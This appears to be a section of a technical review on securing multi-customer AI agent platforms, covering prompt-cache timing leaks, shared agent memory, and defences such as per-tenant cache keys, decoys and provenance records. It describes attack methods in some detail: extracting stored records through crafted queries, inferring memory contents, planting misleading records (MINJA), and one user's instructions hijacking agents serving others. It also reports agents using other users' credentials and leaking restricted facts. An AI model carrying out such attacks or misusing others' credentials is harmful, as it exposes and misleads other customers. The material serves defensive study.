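The second row is the leak. All five gateways showed the same pattern with Anthropic's models when the request turned caching on.

Fahey (2026) had already examined in *CacheProbe* whether OpenRouter, a large commercial gateway, undid providers' separation by sharing credentials. Sun and colleagues found that it did on the route they compared. One customer could detect another's text in all five trials with OpenRouter's own provider keys, but in none of five when each customer supplied their own key. They found leaks for 12 of 28 popular models, and those 12 carried about a third of the tokens in the sample. Results for another 11 were inconclusive, so the true number may be higher.

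The researchers also recovered unknown text, which Gu and colleagues had not managed. On one commercial service, they identified eight consecutive words that a second test account had written. They knew each word was one of four, so there were 65,536 possible sequences. The experiment took 258 requests. With 2,048 possible words at each position, the same procedure would need 98,370. A form with few possible entries is therefore a more realistic target than a free-text email.

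### Giving each customer a separate prompt cache

A platform can separate customers most clearly by giving each one its own organisation or workspace with the model provider, but it may not be able to get enough of them. Anthropic separates caches by workspace on its own API and allows 100 workspaces per organisation, while OpenAI does not let customers create more organisations themselves, according to Sun and colleagues. A platform with thousands of customers therefore needs to divide the cache within one account.

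OpenAI lets developers attach a `prompt_cache_key` to each request, and its guide recommends a different key for each customer or user whose cache use should stay separate. Sun and colleagues tested this field with one gateway. When two customers shared a key, one could detect the other's text in all three trials. When the gateway gave each customer a different key, detection failed in all three trials, and customers still benefited from caching of their own earlier requests. OpenAI's guide says only that separate keys "help prevent" such probing, which is weaker than its rule about organisations. A platform should therefore use separate organisations for its most sensitive customers where it can.

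The platform should compute the key from the verified login:

```
cache_key = HMAC(secret_key, encode(tenant, user, model))
```

If customers could choose the key, Ben could choose Alder's. The `encode` step should record the length of each value, because joining the values alone would give tenant 12, user 3 the same result as tenant 1, user 23. Every request to the provider, including retries, must also carry the key. Part of the LiteLLM gateway dropped the key, so customers shared a cache again. Platforms that run models themselves can use `cache_salt`, a similar field in the open-source model server vLLM.

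### The cost in lost hits

Adding the tenant to a cache key takes almost no computing time. *Governing the KV Cache* (2026) measured 1.33 microseconds per lookup, compared with about 33 milliseconds to produce the first token from a cached prompt and 150 from an uncached one. The main drawback is that the model has to process the same prompt opening again for each customer.

Gu and colleagues expected this loss to be modest, because different users' prompts rarely share long openings. Agent prompts share them more often, because agents begin each run with the same instructions and tool descriptions. Sun and colleagues examined 17 public prompt openings from coding agents and found between 1,559 and 8,794 reusable tokens in each. In a test where users never repeated their own text, *CacheSolidarity* (2026) found that separate caches for each user produced no hits.

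*Mirage* (2026) and *Selective KV-Cache Sharing to Mitigate Timing Side-Channels in LLM Inference* (2025) measured the effect on time to first token, and Sun and colleagues estimated the effect on cost.

| Test | Shared cache | Separate caches |
|---|---|---|
| 64 customers with the same opening, light load (*Mirage*) | 86 ms | 88 ms |
| The same customers, near full capacity (*Mirage*) | 542 ms | 1,858 ms |
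| Conversations with the Qwen-235B model (*Selective KV-Cache Sharing*) | Baseline | 50% longer |
| Conversations with the DeepSeek-R1 model (*Selective KV-Cache Sharing*) | Baseline | 118% longer |
| 5,713 requests after public agent openings (Sun and colleagues) | Baseline | 2.29 to 3.14 times the cost |

The first four rows come from papers that propose alternatives to full separation and probably show full separation under unfavourable conditions. *Mirage*, for example, gave all 64 customers the same opening. But a busy agent platform may come close to those conditions.

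Providers can instead keep a shared cache and delay the fast replies so that they look slow. Sun and Xiao (2026) found in *Where the Savings Go* that this fails if the provider delays only the request that used the cache. A model server processes requests in a queue, so the time saved on one request also makes those behind it finish earlier. An attacker can look for this effect by timing other requests of their own. On one server running at up to half its capacity, a single attempt almost always revealed whether a text of at least 256 tokens was in the cache. Random delays helped only if they averaged about nine to 16 times the time saved.

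Sun and Xiao also prove that customers cannot gain any speed from each other's text unless they can also learn something about it. They recommend separate caches for any groups that must not learn about each other.

A platform can still share text that is already public. Sun and colleagues tested a design that shares the agent's standard instructions and tool descriptions, then adds the customer's key before the first private token. In their simulation, this raised costs by only 1.7% to 2.5% over a fully shared cache, and no customer could reuse another's private tokens. The design needs a provider or model server that can apply the key partway through a prompt. User-specific instructions, retrieved documents, tool results and memory must all come after that point. Caches often work in blocks, which were 128 tokens long in the simulation, so that point must also fall at the end of a block.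 Otherwise the last shared block would include the start of Ana's private text.

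## Deciding whose past runs an agent may draw on

Separate sandboxes and caches keep data left over from one customer's run out of another's. A platform deliberately gives up that separation when it lets agents consult a shared memory of past runs. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how much agents gain from old runs, and how much of that gain requires other people's runs.

### What agents gain from old runs

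An agent that has already planned a task can skip most of the planning next time. *Agentic Plan Caching* (2025) tested a system that stores plans from earlier runs and adapts them to similar tasks. Across five sets of tasks, it cut costs by 50% and waiting time by 27% on average, and reached about 97% of the best accuracy. Ana reconciles invoices every month, so her agent could get much of this saving by reusing her own plans.

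Other people's runs help an agent learn sooner. *Revolutionizing Long-Term Memory in AI* (2026) compared ten agents that pooled their experience with one agent working alone. The ten reached a success rate of 62% after 50 questions each, while the lone agent needed 500. The total was 500 questions in both cases, so pooling spread the trial and error across more agents. The ten agents answered the same 50 questions in different orders, whereas two companies' accounts would have much less in common.

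Hu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Others, Acting for You*, measured the two sources of gain separately. They tested four recent models on web navigation, on personal errands such as deliveries and travel, and on coding under a user's own rules. The table gives scores out of 100, averaged across the four models. Each column uses a different measure, so scores can be compared only within a column.

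| What the agent could consult | Web | Errands | Coding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 36.0 | 7.1 | 1.9 |
| The user's preferences | Not tested | 22.0 | 64.6 |
| Also lessons from the user's own runs | 43.3 | 22.4 | 67.3 |
| Also lessons from other users' runs | 46.5 | 24.2 | 68.6 |
| Also other users' preferences | Not tested | 22.8 | 64.4 |

On the web tasks, which had no preferences to store, lessons from the user's own runs added 7.3 points and lessons from other users added another 3.2. Even the 3.2 points probably overstate the value of sharing for a regular user, because the researchers had removed the user's own runs on the website each task used, and sharing helped most when the user had little relevant experience.

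For errands and coding, most of the improvement came from the user's own preferences, which a platform can store without keeping any runs for reuse. Other users' preferences made the results worse. With Qwen, one of the models, giving the agent the user's whole history worked better than the shared lessons on errands but much worse on coding. A platform can therefore improve results a good deal with each user's own history before it needs anyone else's.

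### How a stored run enters another user's prompt

The usual mechanism resembles the semantic cache described earlier, except that the old material goes to the model as an example instead of straight to the user. Wang, He and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Privacy Risks in LLM Agent Memory*, write it as follows:

```
E(q, M) = { (q_i, s_i) in M : f(q, q_i) is in the top k }
s = LLM(C || E(q, M) || q)
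```

M is the memory, and each record in it pairs an earlier request, q_i, with the agent's solution, s_i. The function f measures how similar an earlier request is to the new one, q. The platform picks the k most similar records and joins them to its standing instructions, C, and the new request. The model uses all of this to produce a new solution, s.

Suppose Ben asks, "Reconcile March invoices with payments", and k is 2. The similarity scores here are invented.

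| Stored request | Owner | Similarity | In Ben's prompt? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Reconcile Alder's March invoices with payments" | Ana | 0.94 | Yes |
| "Find invoices that Alder has paid twice" | Ana's colleague | 0.77 | Yes |
| "Match Birch's bank statement to its ledger" | Ben | 0.71 | No |
| "Draft a reminder to a late customer" | Ben | 0.35 | No |

The model working for Ben now has two of Alder's requests and their solutions in its context. The function f compares only the wording of requests, so a record's owner does not affect its rank.

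The platform can prevent this by replacing M with the subset of records Ben may use. It must do this before ranking. If it took the top two of all four records and then removed the forbidden ones, it would discard both of Alder's and leave Ben with no example, even though his own third-ranked request would have helped.

### Extracting other users' requests

A user can try to make the agent reveal the examples in its prompt. Wang and colleagues tested this on two agents that used GPT-4o. One answered clinicians' questions about health records, and the other shopped on a simulated website. Each had a memory of 200 records from research datasets, which stood in for other users' requests. The attacker could only send queries, as any customer can.

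Each query asked the agent to output the retrieved examples, in a form it could produce, instead of giving it a real task. With 30 queries, the researchers recovered 50 different stored requests from the health agent and 26 from the shopping agent. They tried a query up to three times if it did not return everything, so they made between 30 and 90 attempts on each agent.

For 83% of the queries, the health agent returned every record it had retrieved, and the shopping agent did so for 87%. The attack didn't recover more records mainly because different queries often retrieved the same ones. The health agent retrieved four records per query, so 30 queries could have retrieved 120 different records, but they retrieved only 55.

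The retrieval method therefore had a large effect. The health agent normally used edit distance, which counts the character changes needed to turn one text into another. The shopping agent normally compared embeddings, as a semantic cache does. The researchers tried both methods on both agents and varied the memory size. The table shows how many requests they recovered with 30 queries.

| Agent and retrieval method | 50 records | 200 records | 500 records |
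|---|---|---|---|
| Health, edit distance | 31 | 50 | 59 |
| Health, embeddings | 14 | 20 | 24 |
| Shopping, edit distance | 23 | 46 | 63 |
| Shopping, embeddings | 18 | 26 | 34 |

The attack recovered more requests from a larger memory, but a smaller share of the total. With edit distance, it recovered 62% of the health agent's memory at 50 records and 12% at 500. It also recovered more requests when the health agent used more examples per prompt, increasing from eight requests with one example to 59 with five.

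Despite these differences, embeddings are not a defence, because an attacker who has worked out the retrieval method can write queries on varied subjects to retrieve more varied records. On the shopping agent with embeddings, this raised the number of records recovered with 50 queries from 32 to 49. Using a weaker model doesn't solve the problem either. Llama 3 70B revealed only 17 requests, but it completed just 8% of its ordinary shopping tasks, against about 40% for GPT-4o.

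These counts are for GPT-4o, a 2024 model, so current models may comply more or less often. But a platform doesn't have to rely on the model to refuse. If Ben's queries can retrieve only Ben's records, they cannot reveal Ana's, whatever the model does. Gao, Chen and colleagues (2026) agree in *Isolated but Exposed* that separate memories rule out this attack "by construction".

They also found that a separate memory, which protects Ana from Ben, does not protect her from malicious tools her agent uses. Agents often put details from memory into the arguments they send to tools. A malicious tool can return text that makes the agent look up more memories and send those too. In simulations with GPT-5 mini, such a tool obtained 47% of a victim's records after the victim had triggered it 20 times.

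### Finding out whether a record exists

An attacker may already suspect a fact and only want to confirm it. Suppose Ben has heard that Alder gets a 15% discount from a supplier called Crane. If he finds that the agent's memory contains that statement, he has good evidence that the rumour is true. Researchers call this kind of check membership inference.

Chen, Pang and Wang (2026), in *MRMMIA*, developed an attack that uses only the agent's replies:

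1. A model turns the suspected statement into five questions about different details, such as the supplier or the size of the discount.
2. Each question also asks the agent how it knows the answer.
3. Another model scores how well each reply matches the statement.
4. The attacker averages the five scores and concludes that the memory contains the statement if the average exceeds a threshold.

The follow-up question in step 2 separates remembered answers from guesses. An agent may guess correctly from related memories or general knowledge, but it usually explains a guess differently from an answer it remembers. Without the follow-up, the attack found none of the stored statements at the researchers' strict threshold.

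With the threshold set to wrongly accept 1% of absent statements, the attack identified between 45% and 91% of those present, depending on the dataset and memory software. An instruction to keep memories private hardly helped, lowering the detection rate from 72% to 69% in one test.

An attacker with a long list of guesses would still make many mistakes. If the memory contained 10 of 1,000 candidate statements, an attack with a 72% detection rate would find about seven of them but also wrongly accept about 10 of the other 990, so most of its positive results would be wrong. The attack is better suited to testing a single well-founded suspicion, like Ben's.

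The experiment used a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, and mostly assumed that the attacker knew the exact wording of the statement. It also studied memories that belong to one user. The attacker has to question an agent that reads the memory, so they would need access to the victim's agent to attack a personal memory. When customers share a memory, anyone with an account can question an agent that reads it.

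### Decoys that reveal an attacker

A platform that does share a memory can watch for people trying to extract its contents. *MemPot* (Wang, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) added decoy records that contained no private information and were written so that queries like an attacker's would retrieve them often and ordinary requests would not. In a memory of 300 records, it used about 12 decoys.

A single odd query is weak evidence, so the system combines evidence across a conversation. After each turn, it divides the number of retrieved decoys by the number of retrieved real records, adding a small constant to both to avoid dividing by zero. It multiplies the ratios from successive turns and blocks the user if the product reaches 9, a threshold derived from accepting a 10% chance of each kind of error.

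For example, suppose the constant is 0.5 and each of an attacker's queries retrieves three decoys and one real record. The ratio is 3.5 ÷ 1.5, or about 2.3. The product is 5.4 after two turns and 12.7 after three, so the system blocks the attacker on the third turn. An ordinary user who retrieves one decoy and three real records has a ratio of 0.43, which moves the product away from the limit.

The researchers tested this against three versions of the extraction attack by Wang and colleagues, with DeepSeek-V3.2 as the agent's model. The average time to detection ranged from one to eight turns. At a threshold that would flag 1% of normal users, the system caught 81% to 100% of the attacks. The shopping agent's success rate fell from 44.6% to 43.8%.

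Eight turns with four records each can still expose up to 32 records before the block. A platform with 100,000 users would also flag about 1,000 innocent people at that threshold. The researchers trained the decoys on samples of the attacks that the decoys later detected, so a new kind of attack might avoid them. Decoys are useful as an alarm inside a memory that a group legitimately shares, but they don't replace a limit on who can retrieve which records.

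### When colleagues share a memory and nobody attacks

Many leaks happen without an attacker. *PiSAs* (Gupta, Mohammadi Sepahvand et al., 2026) contains 265 scenarios in which cooperative colleagues share an agent system to complete a task such as scheduling an event or discharging a patient. Each fact has one label for whether the task requires it and another for which colleagues may see it. Scheduling a meeting, for example, requires the fact that someone is busy from 10 to 11, but not the fact that they have a medical appointment then.

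The researchers counted two kinds of violation. One occurs when the system uses or passes on a fact that is inappropriate for the task, and the other when any fact reaches a colleague who should not see it. They tested eight models on a sample of 90 scenarios, with a strict privacy instruction and no memory. They ran each scenario three times and counted a fact as leaked if it leaked in any run. These are the results when each colleague had a separate agent that could question the others:

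| Model | Inappropriate facts used or passed on | Restricted facts that reached the wrong person | Tasks completed correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | 47.5% | 33.6% | 39.3% |
| Kimi K3 | 19.7% | 15.2% | 57.8% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 24.8% | 17.1% | 47.0% |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 17.3% | 16.0% | 51.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 10.4% | 11.9% | 58.9% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 11.4% | 10.2% | 71.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 9.2% | 13.4% | 59.3% |
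| GPT-6 Astra | 11.9% | 13.1% | 41.9% |

Newer models leaked much less than Kimi K2.5, but each of the eight still exposed at least a tenth of the restricted facts. Using separate agents reduced leakage, but fewer tasks were completed correctly. When one agent could see everyone's data, the models used or passed on 36.8% of inappropriate facts on average and completed 72% of tasks correctly. With separate agents, the averages were 19.0% and 53%.

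The researchers then gave GPT-5.6 Sol different kinds of memory: private, where each agent had its own store; shared, where every agent could read and write one common store; and hybrid, which combined the two. Here they reported how many of the required facts the system gathered, not how many tasks it completed.

| Memory | Required facts gathered | Inappropriate facts used or passed on | Restricted facts that reached the wrong person | Messages between agents |
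|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.9% | 9.2% | 13.4% | 12.9 |
| Private | 47.1% | 9.4% | 13.4% | 12.0 |
| Shared | 68.2% | 9.1% | 34.4% | 3.1 |
| Hybrid | 66.9% | 7.7% | 33.9% | 3.1 |

Shared memory let the agents gather more of what they needed with about a quarter of the messages, but it exposed two and a half times as many restricted facts. Hybrid memory exposed almost as many. Its agents had a private store but still wrote restricted facts to the common one. An audit of messages alone would have missed this exposure, because the agents exchanged the facts through memory instead.

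The memories in this experiment lasted for a single run, so the results show what happens when several people can read one store, but not how leaks accumulate over months of reuse. Some of the violations are also debatable, because human reviewers agreed with the benchmark's labels for who may see a fact in 80.6% of cases. Labeling errors at that rate could shift the percentages, but they would not easily explain the jump from 13% to 34%, since the labels were the same with and without memory.

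### Why the model's judgement is the weak point

Every *PiSAs* scenario has a solution that reveals nothing inappropriate, so a system that could identify the facts a task required could protect privacy and still produce a correct result. But stricter privacy instructions made the agents hold back required facts as well as inappropriate ones. In a smaller test of GPT-5.6 Sol with separate agents and no memory, the strictest instruction cut the use of inappropriate facts from 31.8% to 10.3%, but it also cut the share of required facts that the agents gathered, from 67.7% to 50.1%.

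Mistakes were most common where it was hardest to judge whether a fact should be used. Working as a single agent, GPT-5.6 Sol used only 0.2% of personal facts unrelated to the task. It used 35.7% of private details attached to a fact it needed, such as the reason for an absence, and 42.9% of facts that looked relevant but should not have affected the decision.

A further experiment on assigning work tickets separated the judgement from the rest of the task. It found that the model often failed to produce a clean version of a sensitive detail but could use one well when given it. Marking a detail as sensitive reduced violations only slightly, from 18.0% to 16.5%. When the researchers also supplied a clean version, such as "unavailable from 10 to 11", violations fell to 5.9% and the share of tasks completed correctly rose from 26.7% to 49.3%.

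Gupta and colleagues point out that a real platform rarely has the clean version in advance. This matters for shared memory because a model usually decides what to save. If Ana's agent writes a lesson about late payments, it has to separate the general method from the supplier's name and Alder's terms, and the models here did poorly at that kind of separation.

### Choosing whose runs to reuse

A platform can draw the boundary in several places. The table takes Ben's view.

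| Policy | What Ben's agent can use | What the platform gives up |
|---|---|---|
| No reuse | No past runs | Savings on repeated work, even Ben's own |
| Per user | Ben's runs | Help with tasks that are new to Ben |
| Per tenant | All of Birch's runs | Privacy between colleagues |
| Access rights on each entry | Birch's runs that Ben has a right to see | Many useful entries, and the effort of keeping rights current |
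| Reviewed lessons across tenants | Ben's runs and general lessons from all customers | Detail, speed and reviewers' time |

Reusing no runs suits work that is highly sensitive or rarely repeated. A platform with this policy can still store preferences, which produced most of the gain on errands and coding in the tests by Hu and colleagues.

Giving each user a separate memory reduces repeated work and keeps Ana's runs from leaking to Ben. However, a new employee starts with no stored runs and has to rediscover what colleagues already know. If one person works for several tenants, as Carla does, the platform has to separate her memory by tenant as well.

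Sharing every run within a tenant solves the new employee's problem, but it also lets the agent draw on Ana's payroll run for anyone at Alder who makes a similar request. The *PiSAs* results suggest that instructions to the model will not keep the details private.

Access rights on each entry are a compromise. *Collaborative Memory* (Rezazadeh, Li and colleagues, 2025) proposed a design of this type for users with unequal permissions. The hard part is deciding who may read a new entry. A cautious rule is to admit only people who may read every source that the run used:

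```
readers(entry) = readers(source 1) ∩ readers(source 2) ∩ ...
```

Ana's reconciliation used a ledger and a bank account that the whole accounts department may see, but it also used her mailbox, which only she may see. Under this rule, nobody else can read the entry. The platform could ignore the mailbox when deciding who may read the entry if the lesson came only from the ledger, but the model read all three sources together, so the platform can't easily tell whether it did. Many entries will therefore be private, and the results may differ little from giving each user a separate memory. The platform should also work out who may read an entry when somebody searches, rather than when it saves the entry, because permissions change.

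Access rights leave another problem, as Hu and colleagues point out. Permission to read a record does not make it suitable for the reader. Their own system, ShareMem, shares procedures and leaves out the values that belong to one user. Ana's 2% rule would become two entries:

| Store | Entry |
|---|---|
| Shared | "Before matching payments, look up how large a shortfall the user accepts" |
| Ana's own | "Accepts a shortfall of up to 2%" |

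Ben's agent would get the advice to check and then find that Birch's own answer is payment in full. The server controls whose preferences an agent can search, so Ben's agent cannot look up Ana's.

This is the most promising form for lessons shared between tenants, but ShareMem relies on a model to remove the private values, and its tests measured usefulness, not leakage. So a person should review each lesson before it leaves a tenant. The safest lessons to share are about tools, such as that a certain bank's export puts the month before the day. A reviewer should reject any lesson that makes sense for only one company, because its content may identify the source even without a name. Review can also catch wrong or planted lessons.

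### Enforcing the choice

AWS's *AGENTSEC01-BP01 Implement memory isolation and integrity controls*, guidance from Amazon's cloud business, recommends dividing memory by session, user, tenant, agent or group, depending on the work. Access from one division to another should require explicit permission. The guidance allows shared areas that are deliberately designed and authorized, such as product information for all support agents, but warns against sharing by default.

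In AWS's memory service, each area has a path, and the service fills in identifiers when an agent makes a call. A bookkeeping platform could use a similar layout:

```
/bookkeeping/{tenant}/{user}/runs        read and write: that user's agent
/bookkeeping/{tenant}/shared/lessons     read only: agents in that tenant
/bookkeeping/shared/tool-notes           read only: all agents
```

Agents cannot write to either shared area. They can propose a lesson, and a separate review process adds it if a person approves. The model therefore does not decide what belongs in the common store, a decision that the agents with hybrid memory made badly in *PiSAs*.

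AWS also attaches a permission policy to the agent's role, so the service refuses a request for a forbidden path even if the agent builds the path incorrectly. But if one role serves every customer and may open anything under `/bookkeeping/`, an agent working for Ben can open a path with Alder's name in it. As with database tools, each run therefore needs a credential limited to its own tenant and user.

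This layout is a sensible default for most platforms. Each user's agent draws on that user's own runs, which supplied more than two thirds of the measured gain on web tasks. New employees get reviewed lessons from their colleagues. The area shared by all customers can stay empty until the platform has evidence that lessons from other companies improve its agents' work enough to justify the review.

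## Keeping reused runs from misleading later users

A reused run can harm a later user even if it reveals nothing private. Ana's rule about payments that are up to 2% short discloses little once Alder's name is removed, but it can still mislead Ben's agent, even if Ben is allowed to read it. This can also happen between colleagues, because they may use the same words to mean different things.

### One user's convention in another user's answer

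*No Attacker Needed* (Yang, Li et al., 2026) studies cases in which every user acts in good faith. In its opening example, a user asks an agent to count last year's patients and explains that "last year" means the past 12 months. The agent correctly answers 2 and stores the exchange. A second user then asks for last year's patients but means the calendar year. The right answer is 0, but the agent applies the stored meaning and answers 2.

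The researchers distinguish three types of convention that can spread in this way. These examples come from their tests on hospital records:

| Type | What the earlier user asked for | What a later user received |
|---|---|---|
| Meaning | Count microbiology cultures as lab tests | The wrong list of the five most frequent lab tests |
| Data transformation | Report a number of visits only as "zero" or "nonzero" | "Nonzero" instead of 1 |
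| Procedure | Count each patient once when ranking procedures | A ranking by patients instead of by procedures performed |

They tested two agents. EHRAgent answers questions about hospital records by writing code, and it keeps past questions and their code in a shared memory. The researchers ran it on two medical datasets, MIMIC-III and eICU. The other agent worked in a simulated Slack workspace, where it could read the whole history of its conversations with every user. Each test compared the same task with and without the earlier user's record:

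1. The researchers chose a later task that the agent completed correctly without the record.
2. They added the earlier user's exchange to the shared memory or conversation.
3. They ran the later task again, three times for each pair of users.
4. They counted the runs in which the added record changed the result.

The contamination rate was 60% on MIMIC-III, 71% on eICU and 57% on Slack. The agent had succeeded at every task without the record, which is good evidence that the record caused the failures.

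These percentages do not measure how often ordinary users would get wrong answers, because the researchers wrote all 34 conventions by hand and paired them with related tasks that the conventions could spoil. EHRAgent also retrieved four of the only five records in its memory, so even a random choice would have included the added record 80% of the time. On a real platform, a harmful convention has to be stored and then retrieved for someone it does not suit. If that happened in one request out of 50, a 60% contamination rate would spoil 1.2% of requests.

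All the agents ran on GPT-4o. In the Slack tests, GPT-4o also judged whether the agent had followed the old convention. Some of the resulting changes did little damage, such as an unwanted "Action item" line at the end of a summary.

*Whose Credential Is It?* (2026) found a similar problem with more serious consequences. It tested agents whose shared memory contained several users' login credentials, in a simulated environment with 99 users. With no attacker present, agents sometimes acted in the wrong person's account. In 29 runs, the agent used another user's access token and still passed the official test of task completion. This happened mainly when the memory's only credential for an app belonged to someone else but was worded as if it were the user's. Misuse almost disappeared when the memory also held the user's own credential.

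### Cleaning a record before storing it

Yang and colleagues also tested a clean-up step that rewrites each record before it enters the shared store. A model keeps the main task, the facts and the steps of the solution, and removes local instructions such as "round to the nearest dollar". If it cannot safely separate these instructions from the rest, it stores nothing. The table shows contamination rates before and after this step.

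| Type | MIMIC-III | eICU | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meaning | 59% → 28% | 89% → 63% | 83% → 0% |
| Data transformation | 69% → 47% | 67% → 7% | 20% → 7% |
| Procedure | 44% → 41% | 64% → 50% | 67% → 7% |
| Overall | 60% → 41% | 71% → 33% | 57% → 6% |

The clean-up step worked well on Slack because the convention existed only as text in the conversation. EHRAgent also stored the code that had produced each answer, and the clean-up left conventions in that code. In one case, a user wanted only the size of a change in a patient's breathing rate, so the agent wrote code that subtracted the lowest value from the highest. The clean-up removed that request from the question but kept the code. A later user who asked for the ordinary change got 26 instead of −1.

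Ana's rule could survive in the same way. A cleaned record might contain no mention of a permitted shortfall but still include this line:

```
settled = payment >= 0.98 * invoice
```

An automated check could look for a suspicious number like this, or for a rounding function. Procedures are harder to remove because they can shape a whole program, including which tables it joins and in what order. The agent also seemed to copy old code more often on MIMIC-III, whose 17 tables make it harder to write a correct query from scratch.

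A safer design stores a cleaned description of the method and has the agent write new code each time, which loses some of the savings from reuse. Yang and colleagues suggest this design but did not test it. They measured how much contamination the clean-up removed, but not how much useful experience it destroyed.

The failures that remain are easy to miss. On eICU, 98% of contaminated runs gave a wrong answer and 2% gave none. On MIMIC-III, 41% gave no answer, probably because altered code was more likely to crash on the more complicated database. A user who sees a crash at least knows that something went wrong. With the clean-up, 84% of the remaining failures on eICU were still wrong answers, so about 28% of all runs there misled the user without warning.

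### Planting a record on purpose

An attacker can also use stored runs to mislead later users deliberately. *Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction* (Dong, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack, MINJA, in which an ordinary user plants misleading records in a shared memory by talking to the agent. The attacker cannot edit the memory, so they write queries that lead the agent to add the harmful records itself. In one test, the attacker aimed to make later questions about one patient return another patient's data.

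The researchers attacked agents for health records, online shopping and general knowledge that ran on GPT-4 and GPT-4o. On average, 98.2% of the attacker's queries produced a harmful record, and the agents followed the planted reasoning on 76.8% of later questions about the chosen subject. That share ranged from 57% on MIMIC-III to 99% for one of the shopping agents. Performance on other subjects hardly changed except in the general knowledge test, so a platform that monitored only overall accuracy could easily miss the attack.

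The shopping agent stored only runs that had satisfied the user. This did not stop the attack, because the attacker was the user judging the runs. A platform should therefore not treat a thumbs-up as evidence that a run is safe for other people.

Devarangadi Sunil, Sinha and colleagues (2026) argued in *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* that the attack is much weaker when the memory already contains honest records. With GPT-4o-mini, it succeeded 62% of the time when the memory started empty, but only about 7% when it started with six honest records, two of them about the targeted patient. The success rate rose to 38% when the agent retrieved ten records at a time instead of three and the attacker planted four malicious records instead of two.

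That test covered one pair of patients and used far fewer attack queries than the original. It also retrieved records by comparing their spelling, which favoured honest records that named only the targeted patient. When Dong and colleagues raised the number of harmless queries from 25 to 100, the attack's success rate on MIMIC-III fell from 69% to 31%, but it stayed above 80% on eICU and in the shopping test. Honest records seem to help when they are similar enough to a victim's question to be retrieved ahead of the planted ones. A new customer, or one with an unusual task, would have less of this protection.

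Agents that share a conversation are also vulnerable. In *MURMUR*, Patlan, Sheng and colleagues (2025) had one user give an agent an instruction that looked like a general policy, then checked whether the agent applied it to other users' tasks.

| Model | Attack succeeded | With a filter on users' messages |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 84.9% | 56.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | 69.4% | 43.3% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 51.0% | 30.7% |
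| GPT-4.1 nano | 18.8% | 6.8% |

Standard prompt injections hidden in tool results succeeded less than 4% of the time against the same models. The models' defences against these injections rely on telling instructions apart from data, but an agent in a group is supposed to follow instructions from its users. The models often failed to work out whose task an instruction applied to. When an attack succeeded in a session with five other tasks, it usually affected at least four of them.

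The researchers also carried out the attack on two available products, Continua and ElizaOS, using their own accounts. As a defence, they grouped users by task and let the agent read only the current group's history. No attack then crossed between groups, but the agent completed 67% of Slack tasks, down from 81%, partly because the system sometimes put users in the wrong group. An attacker inside a group could still mislead its other members.

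The problem persists in newer models. *When Successful Collaboration Becomes an Attack Surface* (2026) tested Gemma 4 31B in teams of agents, on questions it had answered correctly with a clean memory. With poisoned memory, it gave the planted wrong answer a probability of 0.61 before the malicious agent had said anything. The experiment involved several agents, not several customers, but it shows that a stored record can make a recent model favor a wrong answer to a question it would otherwise get right.

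### Why reading the record is not enough

One defence is to have a model inspect each query or record for signs of manipulation. Dong and colleagues tried this with GPT-4o. A prompt written for the health agent caught 131 of 135 attack queries on MIMIC-III but none of the 135 in the shopping test. A general prompt caught 53 of the 135 shopping attacks but flagged 34 of 50 innocent requests on MIMIC-III.

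Devarangadi Sunil and colleagues used a model to help score how trustworthy each record was before storing it. With GPT-4o-mini, the system rejected all 23 candidates that reached it, so it stored nothing new. With Gemini 2.0 Flash, it accepted 82 records with a perfect score, 54 of which were attacks.

An innocent convention is even harder to detect from its text, because nothing in the text is wrong. For example, "Treat a payment up to 2% below the invoice as settled" is good advice at Alder but may not be elsewhere, so the platform needs to record where the rule came from and where it applies.

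### Recording who created an entry, and for what

Provenance is a record of an entry's origin and history. For Ana's rule, it might look like this:

```
entry 812:
    lesson       = "Treat a payment up to 2% below the invoice as settled"
    created_by   = Ana, Alder
    task         = reconcile supplier invoices
    applies_to   = Alder
    derived_from = run 4417
    last_checked = 3 June
```

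The server should fill in the creator and the source run, since a model could get them wrong or an attacker could influence them. The `applies_to` field needs more judgement, because Ana never said her rule was only for Alder. A cautious default is to limit every new entry to the person who created it until somebody has a reason to apply it more widely.

Entries made from other entries need the same information. An agent summarising a poisoned record writes in its usual style, and *MemLineage* (2026) points out that the summary's content looks no different from that of a harmless one. The system in that paper signs each entry's trust label and links the entry to those it came from. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agent memory, gives a useful rule for such links, which is that writing to shared memory may keep or narrow an entry's scope but must never silently widen it. A summary that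 combines Ana's rule with a general banking tip would therefore stay at Alder.

The server should use the `applies_to` field to remove unsuitable entries before the model sees them, because showing the model these labels isn't enough. Hu and colleagues gave agents other users' preferences with the source marked, identified the current user and told the agents not to apply anyone else's values. An audit of failed tasks found that the agents sometimes applied them anyway. The server should also supply the user's own value where there is one, since there was much less misuse in the credential experiment when the right credential was available.

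*AgentKernel* (2026), a design for an agent operating system, marks everything retrieved from memory as data that the agent must not treat as instructions. This may help against planted commands, but it would do little about Ana's rule, which can mislead Ben's agent simply by serving as an example.

Provenance can also expose an attack spread over several accounts. *MemShield* (Deshmukh and Das) checks the metadata of retrieved entries, such as who wrote them and when, for signs of coordinated planting, rather than relying on content alone. For example, twenty similar lessons from five new accounts within an hour would deserve attention even if each one seemed reasonable.

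### Checking an entry again before reuse

An entry that was correct when the platform stored it may be wrong later or for someone else. *MemGuard* (2026) ranks, merges or retires entries using the results of earlier checks, which it keeps attached to each entry, along with how often agents have used the entry and which other entries contradict it. It beat the best competing memory system in all 16 combinations of model and benchmark, by 2.4 to 7.9 percentage points. Most of the gain came from keeping the check results instead of filtering entries once. These tests measured task success, not resistance to poisoning or contamination.

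For important tasks, a platform could turn the comparison used by Yang and colleagues into a live check:

1. Ben's agent reconciles the invoices without any shared entries.
2. It does the work again with them.
3. If the results differ, the platform finds which entry caused the difference.
4. It asks Ben, for example, "Do you accept payments up to 2% short?"

Running a task both with and without the stored entry, then comparing the results, roughly doubles the cost of the task and removes any saving from reuse, so it makes most sense the first time an entry reaches a new user or tenant. The agent must also be able to do the task without the entry, or the platform has no second result to compare.

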